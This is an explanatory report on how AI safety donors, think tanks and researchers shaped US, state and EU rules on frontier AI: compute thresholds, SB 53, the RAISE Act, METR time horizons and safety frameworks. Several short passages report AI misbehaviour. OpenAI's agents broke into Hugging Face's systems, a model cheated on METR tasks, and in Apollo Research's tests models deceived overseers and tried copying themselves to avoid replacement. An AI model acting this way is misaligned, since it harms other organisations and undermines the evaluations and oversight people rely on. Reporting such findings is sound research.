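Matheny became RAND's chief executive after leaving the White House, where he was an adviser. He spent part of the October gift on a programme that trains future government advisers in technology policy. RAND received $26 million in these three grants within about seven months.

The donors also had a stake in the industry. Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first big fundraising round, which raised $124 million in 2021. According to the Washington Examiner, his holding had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Others had personal links to the company. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's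 president, Daniela Amodei. In September 2023, Matheny became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to oversee its mission.

After the transfer, Moskovitz no longer gains personally if Anthropic does well, but charities that hold or expect AI shares will still have more to give. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

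### The case against the network

Bordelon's article remains the fullest version of the criticism. According to it, one couple's fortune paid for think tanks that advise Congress, researchers who testify there and aides who help write the bills, and the couple had money in a company that those bills would regulate. Even if everyone involved were sincere, senators would still be hearing one view from several people who appeared independent of each other.

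Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would steer lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress has little time for technology and may get only one chance to legislate. Raji also warned that licensing, which several of the network's experts favoured, would protect the few companies rich enough to comply.

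Ethics specialists objected to the arrangement. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure and thought paying through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the source of the money. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND gave critics another reason for suspicion when he sent a licensing proposal to several people at a rival funder's network. He told them he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the document was unfinished.

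In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the commerce secretary about IPA loans. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he cited critics who feared that fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Agencies do not have to report the loans to the government's central personnel office, so Congress cannot easily count them. Cruz suspected that loans explained how the Biden administration had completed so many AI tasks after hiring only 150 people. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced similar letters to three other agencies.

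Cruz wrote that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside", but his main examples were two rich individuals, Moskovitz and former Google head Eric Schmidt. According to Politico, Schmidt had used the IPA to fund associates' posts in the White House science office. Cruz's letter cites Bordelon's article as the source for its critics, so it adds little independent evidence. Cruz also reached his conclusion before he had the list of loaned staff he was requesting.

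Later that year Cruz asked the Justice Department to look into whether foreign organisations should have registered as foreign agents. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) names GovAI, which had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco and lobbied American officials.

Critics on the left use much of the same evidence to make a different complaint. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) and *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) blame people worried about future catastrophe for Biden's economic hostility towards China. Gyauch-Lewis argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. Right-wing critics think the network holds back American AI, while Jacobin thinks it attacks China on America's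 behalf. Both assume that the network gets the policies it wants, an assumption that needs proof.

### What the defenders say

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that money motivated the foundation, its donors or its grantees. He said that the OpenAI grant bought no shares and that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies in particular. Critics replied that rich companies can afford the burden. The companies disagreed about licensing in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". If the network was working for Anthropic, it was promoting licensing against the public position of one of the company's founders.

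Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen fellows for belief in long-term AI risk. Bordelon found a 2022 document describing the fellowship as open to people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said candidates did not need any particular worldview. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not send fellows to particular offices. But people who apply to such a programme are likely to care about its founders' concerns, even without screening.

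The Washington Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, which is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy bought anyone's opinions. Matheny, for example, had worried about AI long before CSET existed. But a donor who changes nobody's mind can still decide which of many competing views are held by the people paid to work in Washington near those writing bills. The grants therefore probably affected policy by increasing the number of people there with particular views, but we don't know who would have held those jobs otherwise.

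Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts. Nobody has shown that he broke a rule. Critics such as Stretton would answer that the rules are too weak.

Donors with other interests use similar routes. *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (Axios, 2024) reports that technology executives helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through the IPA. AI companies also hire former officials, and *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that they do so to secure loose regulation and valuable contracts. Removing only the philanthropic fellows would leave Congress more dependent on industry, which has a much larger lobbying budget, though this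 does not excuse undisclosed philanthropic money.

### The attacks of September 2026

A network that journalists can map is also easy to attack. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, Trump dismissed the fear of AI as a hoax and his officials attacked effective altruism. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner 2026) reports that the department's under secretary, Emil Michael, called the thinking behind the safety movement "pretty dystopian". David Sacks called organisations linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold 2026) describes an online campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

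A week later a memo by a Trump political adviser was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". It named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, and pointed out that she is married to Karnofsky. It also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying them directly to Amodei. Like Sacks's remark about "doomers", the memo is poor evidence of the movement's influence.

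Anthropic had been distancing itself from the movement before the memo appeared. Daniela Amodei told WIRED in 2025 that she did not identify with the label. But a company or think tank can disown a label more easily than a grant, and the foundation publishes its grants, so the connections are easy to document. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, attacked organisations that warn about AI over who supports them. Such a connection has probably become a liability for a researcher seeking a post in a Republican administration. It may matter less to a Democratic office, though Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor, with money in an AI company, who called the movement's beliefs crazy.

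The campaign does not seem to have made the public less worried. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. One poll is not enough to measure the effect of the attacks, since people were also reacting to reports of AI agents hacking companies. The attacks also did not stop Trump and Anthropic from signing the September accord, with its external auditors, five days after Axios published its story on the memo.

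## Draft rules that officials adopt

Officials who have to write a rule on AI need more than advice, because they must specify which models the rule covers, what developers must report, and when. Politicians tend to argue over whether to have a rule at all and leave these details to staff, few of whom have the time or training to work them out. A research group that has already written the clause can therefore settle a detail that nobody more powerful cares about. Its best chance comes when a policy window opens and staff have only weeks to produce a text.

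A Senate hearing on 19 September 2023, six weeks before President Joe Biden signed his main AI order, illustrated the shortage of AI talent in government (U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the three think tank witnesses that he understood about half of what they recommended and that it was unreasonable to expect senators to draft such a bill. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who had recently left the Defense Department, called the shortage dramatic. His old AI office was allowed 100 staff, but the military personnel it received did not necessarily know anything about AI.

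Senator James Lankford wanted a definition of "responsible AI". Jeff Alstott of RAND replied that nobody defines a responsible rocket launch either, and that regulators approve launches that point away from people's houses. Lankford liked the comparison but said Congress still had to put something into statutory language. An outside group with a usable clause could have given him that language.

Officials may not use a text that a group has ready. When news came in 2026 that the Trump administration was preparing an order on frontier models, ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) sent the White House its guidance on overseeing them. ARI welcomed the June order and then asked Congress to make the protections mandatory. Whether they should be mandatory was already in dispute, and companies with direct access to the president cared a great deal about the question.

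### Checking the claim about RAND

The best-documented case is President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October. Its fourth section, on safety and security, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry. The section told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training plans, the protection of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests.

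In a September 2024 letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that a senior RAND official had given to Congress (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He was referring to testimony at the September 2023 hearing, published as Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Result |
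|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report clusters; cloud companies are to report foreign customers who train large models | Partly adopted |
| 2. Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations protect them from theft | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> report what protection they have | Same number, weaker duty |
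| 3. Independent assessors examine these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their own test results | Mostly dropped |
| 4. A "safe harbor" where companies and agencies share safety problems | No equivalent | Dropped |
| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | Officials write a screening framework that includes customer checks | Adopted mainly for buyers with federal research money |
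| 6. Sellers screen genetic material above a set length for danger | The same framework covers dangerous sequences, with no length given | Adopted mainly for buyers with federal research money |

So Cruz was wrong about the fourth recommendation and largely wrong about the third. The other four are in the order, but in weaker forms. The third was the most ambitious, since it would have let the government stop a model's release, much as the aviation regulator can refuse a rocket launch. Biden's officials may have liked the idea but lacked the power to adopt it. A president can use an order to direct agencies and apply existing laws, but requiring a licence to release AI models would probably have needed a new law. Alstott made a similar point when he told the senators that no part of government had clear authority over an AI likely to kill millions of people.

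The order more closely resembles an earlier RAND testimony than the one Cruz chose. On 22 June, Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, asked Congress to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples of "large" were 1,000 AI chips, 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 100 billion parameters (weights). Similarly, the order required information and left the decision to release a model with the company. In March, about three months before the June testimony, Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, had made only a general request that officials consider tracking where powerful computing hardware went and how people used it.

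Officials copied only some of those numbers. Matheny suggested 1,000 chips as the threshold for a reportable cluster and Alstott suggested 10,000, while the order covered clusters with a maximum speed of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The best AI chips on sale in 2023 ran at roughly 10<sup>15</sup>, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to qualify. At that speed, it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days. Someone had evidently calculated the order's threshold separately, and it exempted many of the cluster owners whom RAND wanted to cover.

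The order also has provisions that neither testimony suggested, such as a much lower reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### Who wrote section 4

Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4 of the executive order. According to Cruz's letter, which relies on that article, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed it. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

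RAND almost certainly advised the drafters. Even the spokesperson, who described a modest role for RAND, acknowledged this at a time when critics were attacking RAND for giving that advice. The drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many of RAND's sentences remain in the final text.

Sella Nevo, who runs one of RAND's research centres, defended the organisation's role. He told VentureBeat that RAND had advised policymakers for decades and that "it is literally what we do". He added that his own centre's work had not affected the order's security rules. He noted that the provisions on protecting model weights were already in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

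RAND had the timing and access needed to influence the order. Matheny's June testimony came four months before it. He and Alstott had worked together at the White House before joining RAND, and they knew which agencies could do what. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan into the administration, and Buchanan was by then the White House's special adviser on AI. But other advisers also had access and made their proposals early enough.

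The September testimony is much weaker evidence. When the White House announced the company commitments on 21 July, it said it was already developing an executive order. If RAND was helping by September, Alstott may have been recommending measures that he knew were in the draft. The similarity Cruz noticed could then mean that the draft order shaped the testimony.

The order's most distinctive wording closely matches a July 2023 paper by a different group, and the match is unlikely to be chance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, including "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition of a regulated model includes "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Both texts also refer to non-experts designing and synthesising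 weapons, and to offensive hacking.

The paper had 24 authors, none from RAND. They worked at GovAI, the Center for a New American Security, several universities, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among others. The part of the paper's definition about models trained on broad data with self-supervision comes from a 2021 Stanford report, and the order uses it too. An official may have copied the list from the paper, or RAND staff may have put it into a draft they sent. The shared wording shows only that the paper, or an earlier text behind it, reached whoever wrote the order's definition.

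Other parts of the order draw on earlier government work. It directs officials to incorporate existing government guidance on gene synthesis, and its rules on foreign cloud customers build on an order that Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, which is probably why they don't cover American customers. There was also plenty of outside advice. An archived list from the government's National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC, 2025) includes at least four recommendations from October 2023 alone. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), from the same month, proposed identity checks for anyone buying enough computing power to train a frontier model, but it probably came too late to shape the order's text.

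RAND probably helped turn a general worry about powerful models into reporting duties triggered by a specific amount of computation. Without RAND, officials could have found much the same proposal in Anderljung and colleagues' paper, which called for registration and reporting and used the same threshold as an example, so RAND's separate effect may have been small. The few researchers who had worked on regulating AI through computing power probably made a large difference as a group, because hardly anyone else had a rule ready that officials could write down in one line.

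### Why 10<sup>26</sup>

A compute threshold counts the total number of operations, mostly simple multiplications and additions, as an odometer counts total distance. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* described the order's figure as calculations per second, an easy mistake because the order's separate limit for clusters does measure speed.

Regulators would rather measure danger directly, but they usually have to decide whom a rule covers before anyone has tested the model. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a developer knows in advance roughly how much computation it will use. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, and developers who can afford that much computation can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that computation is currently the most suitable measure for identifying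 models that deserve a closer look. They think regulators should use it only for that first step, and then base the developer's obligations on tests of the model.

The threshold was meant to be just above the amount of computation used to train any existing model. Alstott described 10<sup>26</sup> operations as several times more than any earlier AI system had used, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The order therefore placed almost no requirements on models already on sale, which probably made the threshold easier to accept. Nearly a year later, ABC News reported that no publicly available model had reached it.

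It is harder to say who thought of the number. Matheny used it in June 2023, a few weeks before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. But a draft of that paper had been discussed at a workshop before publication, so the figure may have been circulating among researchers for some time. The paper offered it only as an example, without making "a definite recommendation". In 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described it as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny.

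The paper that gave this example had already described its main weakness. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation, so over time models below the threshold become as capable as those it was meant to catch. The paper suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as models improve. It also warned that somebody could release a model just below the threshold and somebody else could train it further.

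Sara Hooker, who ran the research arm of the AI company Cohere, was one of the 24 authors, though according to the paper, authorship did not imply agreement with all of it. A year later she wrote that compute thresholds in their current form were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected for a different reason, asking what would happen if a model needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to cure cancer. His objection is weak against the Biden order, which required only reports, but stronger against a licensing rule.

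Newer models add a problem that did not arise in 2023. The thresholds in force count only the computation used in training, but developers now get much of a model's ability from letting it reason at length, or try many answers, each time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the developer uses more computation each time the model runs.

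### The order's short life

By October 2024 agencies had completed, on schedule, all of the more than one hundred actions the order had set for its first year, according to the White House (2024). The Commerce Department had also proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule but never finished it. The Republican platform that year promised to repeal the order, according to Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024). Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

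The federal threshold lasted less than fifteen months. A drafter can put a research group's clause into an executive order without persuading Congress, and the next president can remove it just as easily. Gene synthesis screening fared better, at least at first. A May 2025 Trump order told officials to revise or replace the screening framework. Security against biological weapons had supporters in both parties, whereas the reporting rules had become associated with Biden.

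In May 2026, Fortune (2026) described Trump's advisers as about to adopt many of the policies they had attacked. The June order restored government testing but not the researchers' training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Defense One (2026) reported that the order gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests to help decide which models it covers. Officials who can test a model for hacking ability have less need to use training compute as a proxy. By the time of the order, state laws had adopted the researchers' threshold.

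### California's second attempt

In California an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and then campaigning for it. This makes outside groups' role in legislation easier to trace in Sacramento than in Washington. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a youth group called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. The Future of Life Institute also supported it.

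The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. The operations threshold plainly came from the federal order, since the bill used the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations". The bill's duties were new and much heavier than the order's. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut a model down and a yearly outside audit, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

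Opponents attacked the threshold along with the rest of the bill. Wiener defended it in a letter to Horowitz's firm as a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Some of the AI industry and several members of Congress had lobbied for a veto, so his stated reason may not have been the decisive one. Still, his public case against the researchers' bill was based on the threshold, a technical detail they had supplied.

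When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and favoured making companies disclose their safety practices, encouraging outside evaluation, protecting whistleblowers and collecting incident reports. It gave thresholds only lukewarm support because a threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on risks that mostly rise gradually.

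Wiener already had a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing, SB 53, before the legislature. In July he added disclosure and incident-reporting duties that he said followed the experts' report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million |
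| Safety plan | Write it, follow it, publish a version | The same, for the larger firms |
| Outside audit | Every year | None required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Catastrophic harm | Attorney general can sue | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules |

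The experts' report almost certainly affected this outcome. Within weeks of the report, Wiener changed his bill in the direction it recommended, and Newsom could sign a bill based on advice he had commissioned. But Newsom had chosen the advisers, and at least one was already known to dislike the first bill. Claire Dunlop's point about expert communities that governments assemble applies here, because Newsom could expect his advisers to recommend something more moderate than SB 1047.

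The sponsors of the vetoed bill, SB 1047, may deserve as much credit for SB 53 as the experts do. SB 1047 already included published safety plans, whistleblower protections and incident reports, so the experts were partly selecting which of its provisions could survive. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and without the fight over the first there might have been no expert group. Industry had also shifted, with several companies already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which burdened it much less than SB 1047 would have.

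The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, which Newsom had criticised and his experts had shown little enthusiasm for, stayed in the law he signed, with the same wording as the federal order that Trump had revoked eight months earlier. Nobody had come up with a replacement that a developer could apply before training. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and it pairs the threshold with a revenue test so that most of the duties don't apply to small companies.

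### How New York rewrote its bill

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill was stronger than SB 53. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, only after the legislature's leaders had agreed to rewrite it. Her office reportedly first proposed replacing the whole text with language from California's SB 53. The two sides settled on a law based largely on SB 53, without the ban on risky releases and with fines of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new oversight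 office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The most influential ready-made text in New York was therefore California's law. Hochul's lawyers could work from a version that a governor had already signed and large companies had said they could accept, while the legislature's bill had neither advantage. Companies also prefer one set of rules to two. This makes the first state to legislate more important to research groups, since later states may copy its compromises as well as its definitions. The safety groups that accepted a weaker bill in California may have unintentionally limited how strong New York's law could be.

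### Europe's lower threshold

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The proposal included no duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The Future of Life Institute and other groups argued from 2021 that this left a large gap, because a flaw in one such model could spread to every product built on it. In May 2022 the French government, which was chairing the negotiations among member states, proposed a text that included duties for general-purpose systems.

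This was six months before ChatGPT appeared, so the chatbot cannot have been the reason for the first version. The groups' warnings are one plausible source, but officials could also have noticed the gap themselves, since large language models were already on the market. ChatGPT made the question more important. In November 2023 France itself, with Germany and Italy, tried to replace binding duties on the most capable models with voluntary codes. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with American ones. Negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached that December.

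The deal also fixed the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for systemic risk. It came less than six weeks after Biden's order, and ABC News described Europe as following the order. European negotiators probably borrowed the type of rule, but they set the threshold ten times lower, so it covered some models already in use. Crossing the European threshold also triggered more requirements. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts the American duty to notify and report with the European duty to carry out evaluations. Clark (2024), of Anthropic, compared the two thresholds from a developer's side in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* and expected anyone above either one to spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies.

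Heim and Koessler, both then at GovAI, published their detailed advice on the European threshold in May 2024. Negotiators had agreed on the number five months earlier, so the paper cannot be its source, though the two may have spoken to officials before then. The paper could still influence later changes to the threshold, which, as Heim and Koessler pointed out, the Commission can make without passing a new law. Officials who use this power will have to decide how to count computation and when a threshold is out of date, and few people outside the companies have worked on either question.

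## Tests and safety practices that become official requirements

A compute threshold is useful only if somebody tracks how much computation developers use and what the resulting models can do. Officials take many of these figures from two outside groups, Epoch AI and METR. Outside groups also devise safety practices, which companies may adopt voluntarily and legislators may later require. METR, for example, helped develop the frontier safety frameworks that now appear in law.

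### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates time horizons. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. An AI agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.

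If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> t

Here α reflects the model's ability and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so log<sub>2</sub> t equals α ÷ β. With invented values of α = 5 and β = 0.5, log<sub>2</sub> t is 10 and the time horizon is 2<sup>10</sup> minutes, or about 17 hours. At an 80% chance, the left side is 1.39 and the horizon falls to about two and a half hours.

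An early version of Claude Mythos scored much like this example. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, lists the model's time horizon as 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. The shorter figure would matter more to a company deciding how much work to hand over unchecked, though headlines usually give the longer one.

By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also made measurement harder. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted attempts where the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

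METR added much longer tasks to its tests in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR also tried work that a computer program cannot mark. It had models design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

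### Why the trend is firmer than the numbers

Critics object most to METR's choice of tasks. Its main suite consists of self-contained problems whose answers a program can check, while most jobs are messier. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's own early results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and train on them. A rising time horizon may therefore be weak evidence of progress on work that depends on judgment, as the November results also suggest.

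The human times are also uncertain. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had to use an expert's estimate of the human time for 29% of the tasks. They also found that for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, the time hardly predicts how difficult the task is for AI. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

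*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could move a single model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

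By either estimate, the time horizon is growing very fast, which is enough information for a minister to decide whether AI needs attention this year. A rule that applied above a certain time horizon would need a reliable figure for each model, and METR can't yet provide one for the strongest models. None of the main laws on frontier models uses a time horizon to determine when its requirements apply.

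### What officials did with the measurements

Governments have cited METR's work without imposing requirements based on it, as the International AI Safety Report did. Britain's AI Security Institute went further in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, using its own tests to estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. The institute had applied METR's way of measuring to a danger that ministers cared about. METR lists the institute as a partner, so the institute is unlikely to have arrived at the same measure by chance.

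In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers also drew on METR's and Epoch AI's figures in a report on AI and economic growth, which argued that countries leading in AI could pull far ahead of the rest. An administration that wanted faster development thus used measurements from a group worried about catastrophe. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls METR's chart a Rorschach test because optimists and pessimists both find their own expectations in it.

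The chart probably had more effect on public debate. Nguyen and Fithian think it helped prompt calls for a slowdown before the summer of 2026, including from Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. But Bengio had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause two years before METR published the chart, so it can only have strengthened his existing view.

Epoch AI's data are closer to the law because legislators chose training computation as their threshold. If a developer publishes enough detail, the estimate is simple. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

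6 × (1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>

Most leading developers no longer publish these figures, so Epoch AI often has to estimate them from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and gets 35% of that speed in practice. The total is about 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold and below California's. Small errors in the estimates could put a model near either threshold on the wrong side of it.

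The British government's discussion paper for the 2023 Bletchley summit used Epoch AI's data to show how quickly computation was growing. Ministers had already called the summit, so the data supported an existing decision. Epoch AI's later counts could matter more. By mid-2025 it had identified more than thirty models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is useful evidence if the European Commission considers raising that threshold. Developers still have to notify the Commission, and outside estimates mainly help officials notice any that haven't.

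Apollo Research's findings are harder to put into a number. In December 2024 it gave six leading models a goal and a situation in which deceiving their overseers would help them reach it, and five of them used deception in at least one test. In some runs a model tried to copy itself to another computer to avoid being replaced. The tests show that models can behave this way in contrived situations, but not how often they would in ordinary use, so they are a poor basis for a threshold. They do give officials a reason to ask developers whether they have looked for such behaviour.

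### Frontier safety frameworks, from proposal to law

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, worked with developers on how a company should respond to dangerous test results. It proposed a set of if-then promises. If tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues.

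Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals published its general account of the idea a week later. Anthropic's policy set safety levels modelled on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and it required new tests whenever effective training computation rose fourfold. Anthropic and ARC Evals developed the idea together. Anthropic's founders already worried about catastrophic risk and might have written something similar alone, but ARC Evals was not tied to one company, which made it easier for Anthropic's rivals to adopt the idea.

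| Date | Step | Who mainly drove it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Testing group and company |
| October 2023 | Britain asks leading companies to publish their safety policies | Government |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at the Seoul summit | British and South Korean governments |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Regulator, with outside experts drafting |
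| September and December 2025 | California and New York require frameworks | Legislators and the bills' sponsors |

The British government picked up the idea within weeks. Before the Bletchley summit, it published a list of good practices for developers that put "responsible capability scaling" first, and it asked companies to explain their own policies. The taskforce organising this work had close links with ARC Evals. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit.

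At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The agreement had no penalties, and some signatories missed the deadline. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the weeks before the deadline, after more than a year of not following Anthropic's example. The timing is good evidence that governments, rather than the testing group, got these companies to publish.

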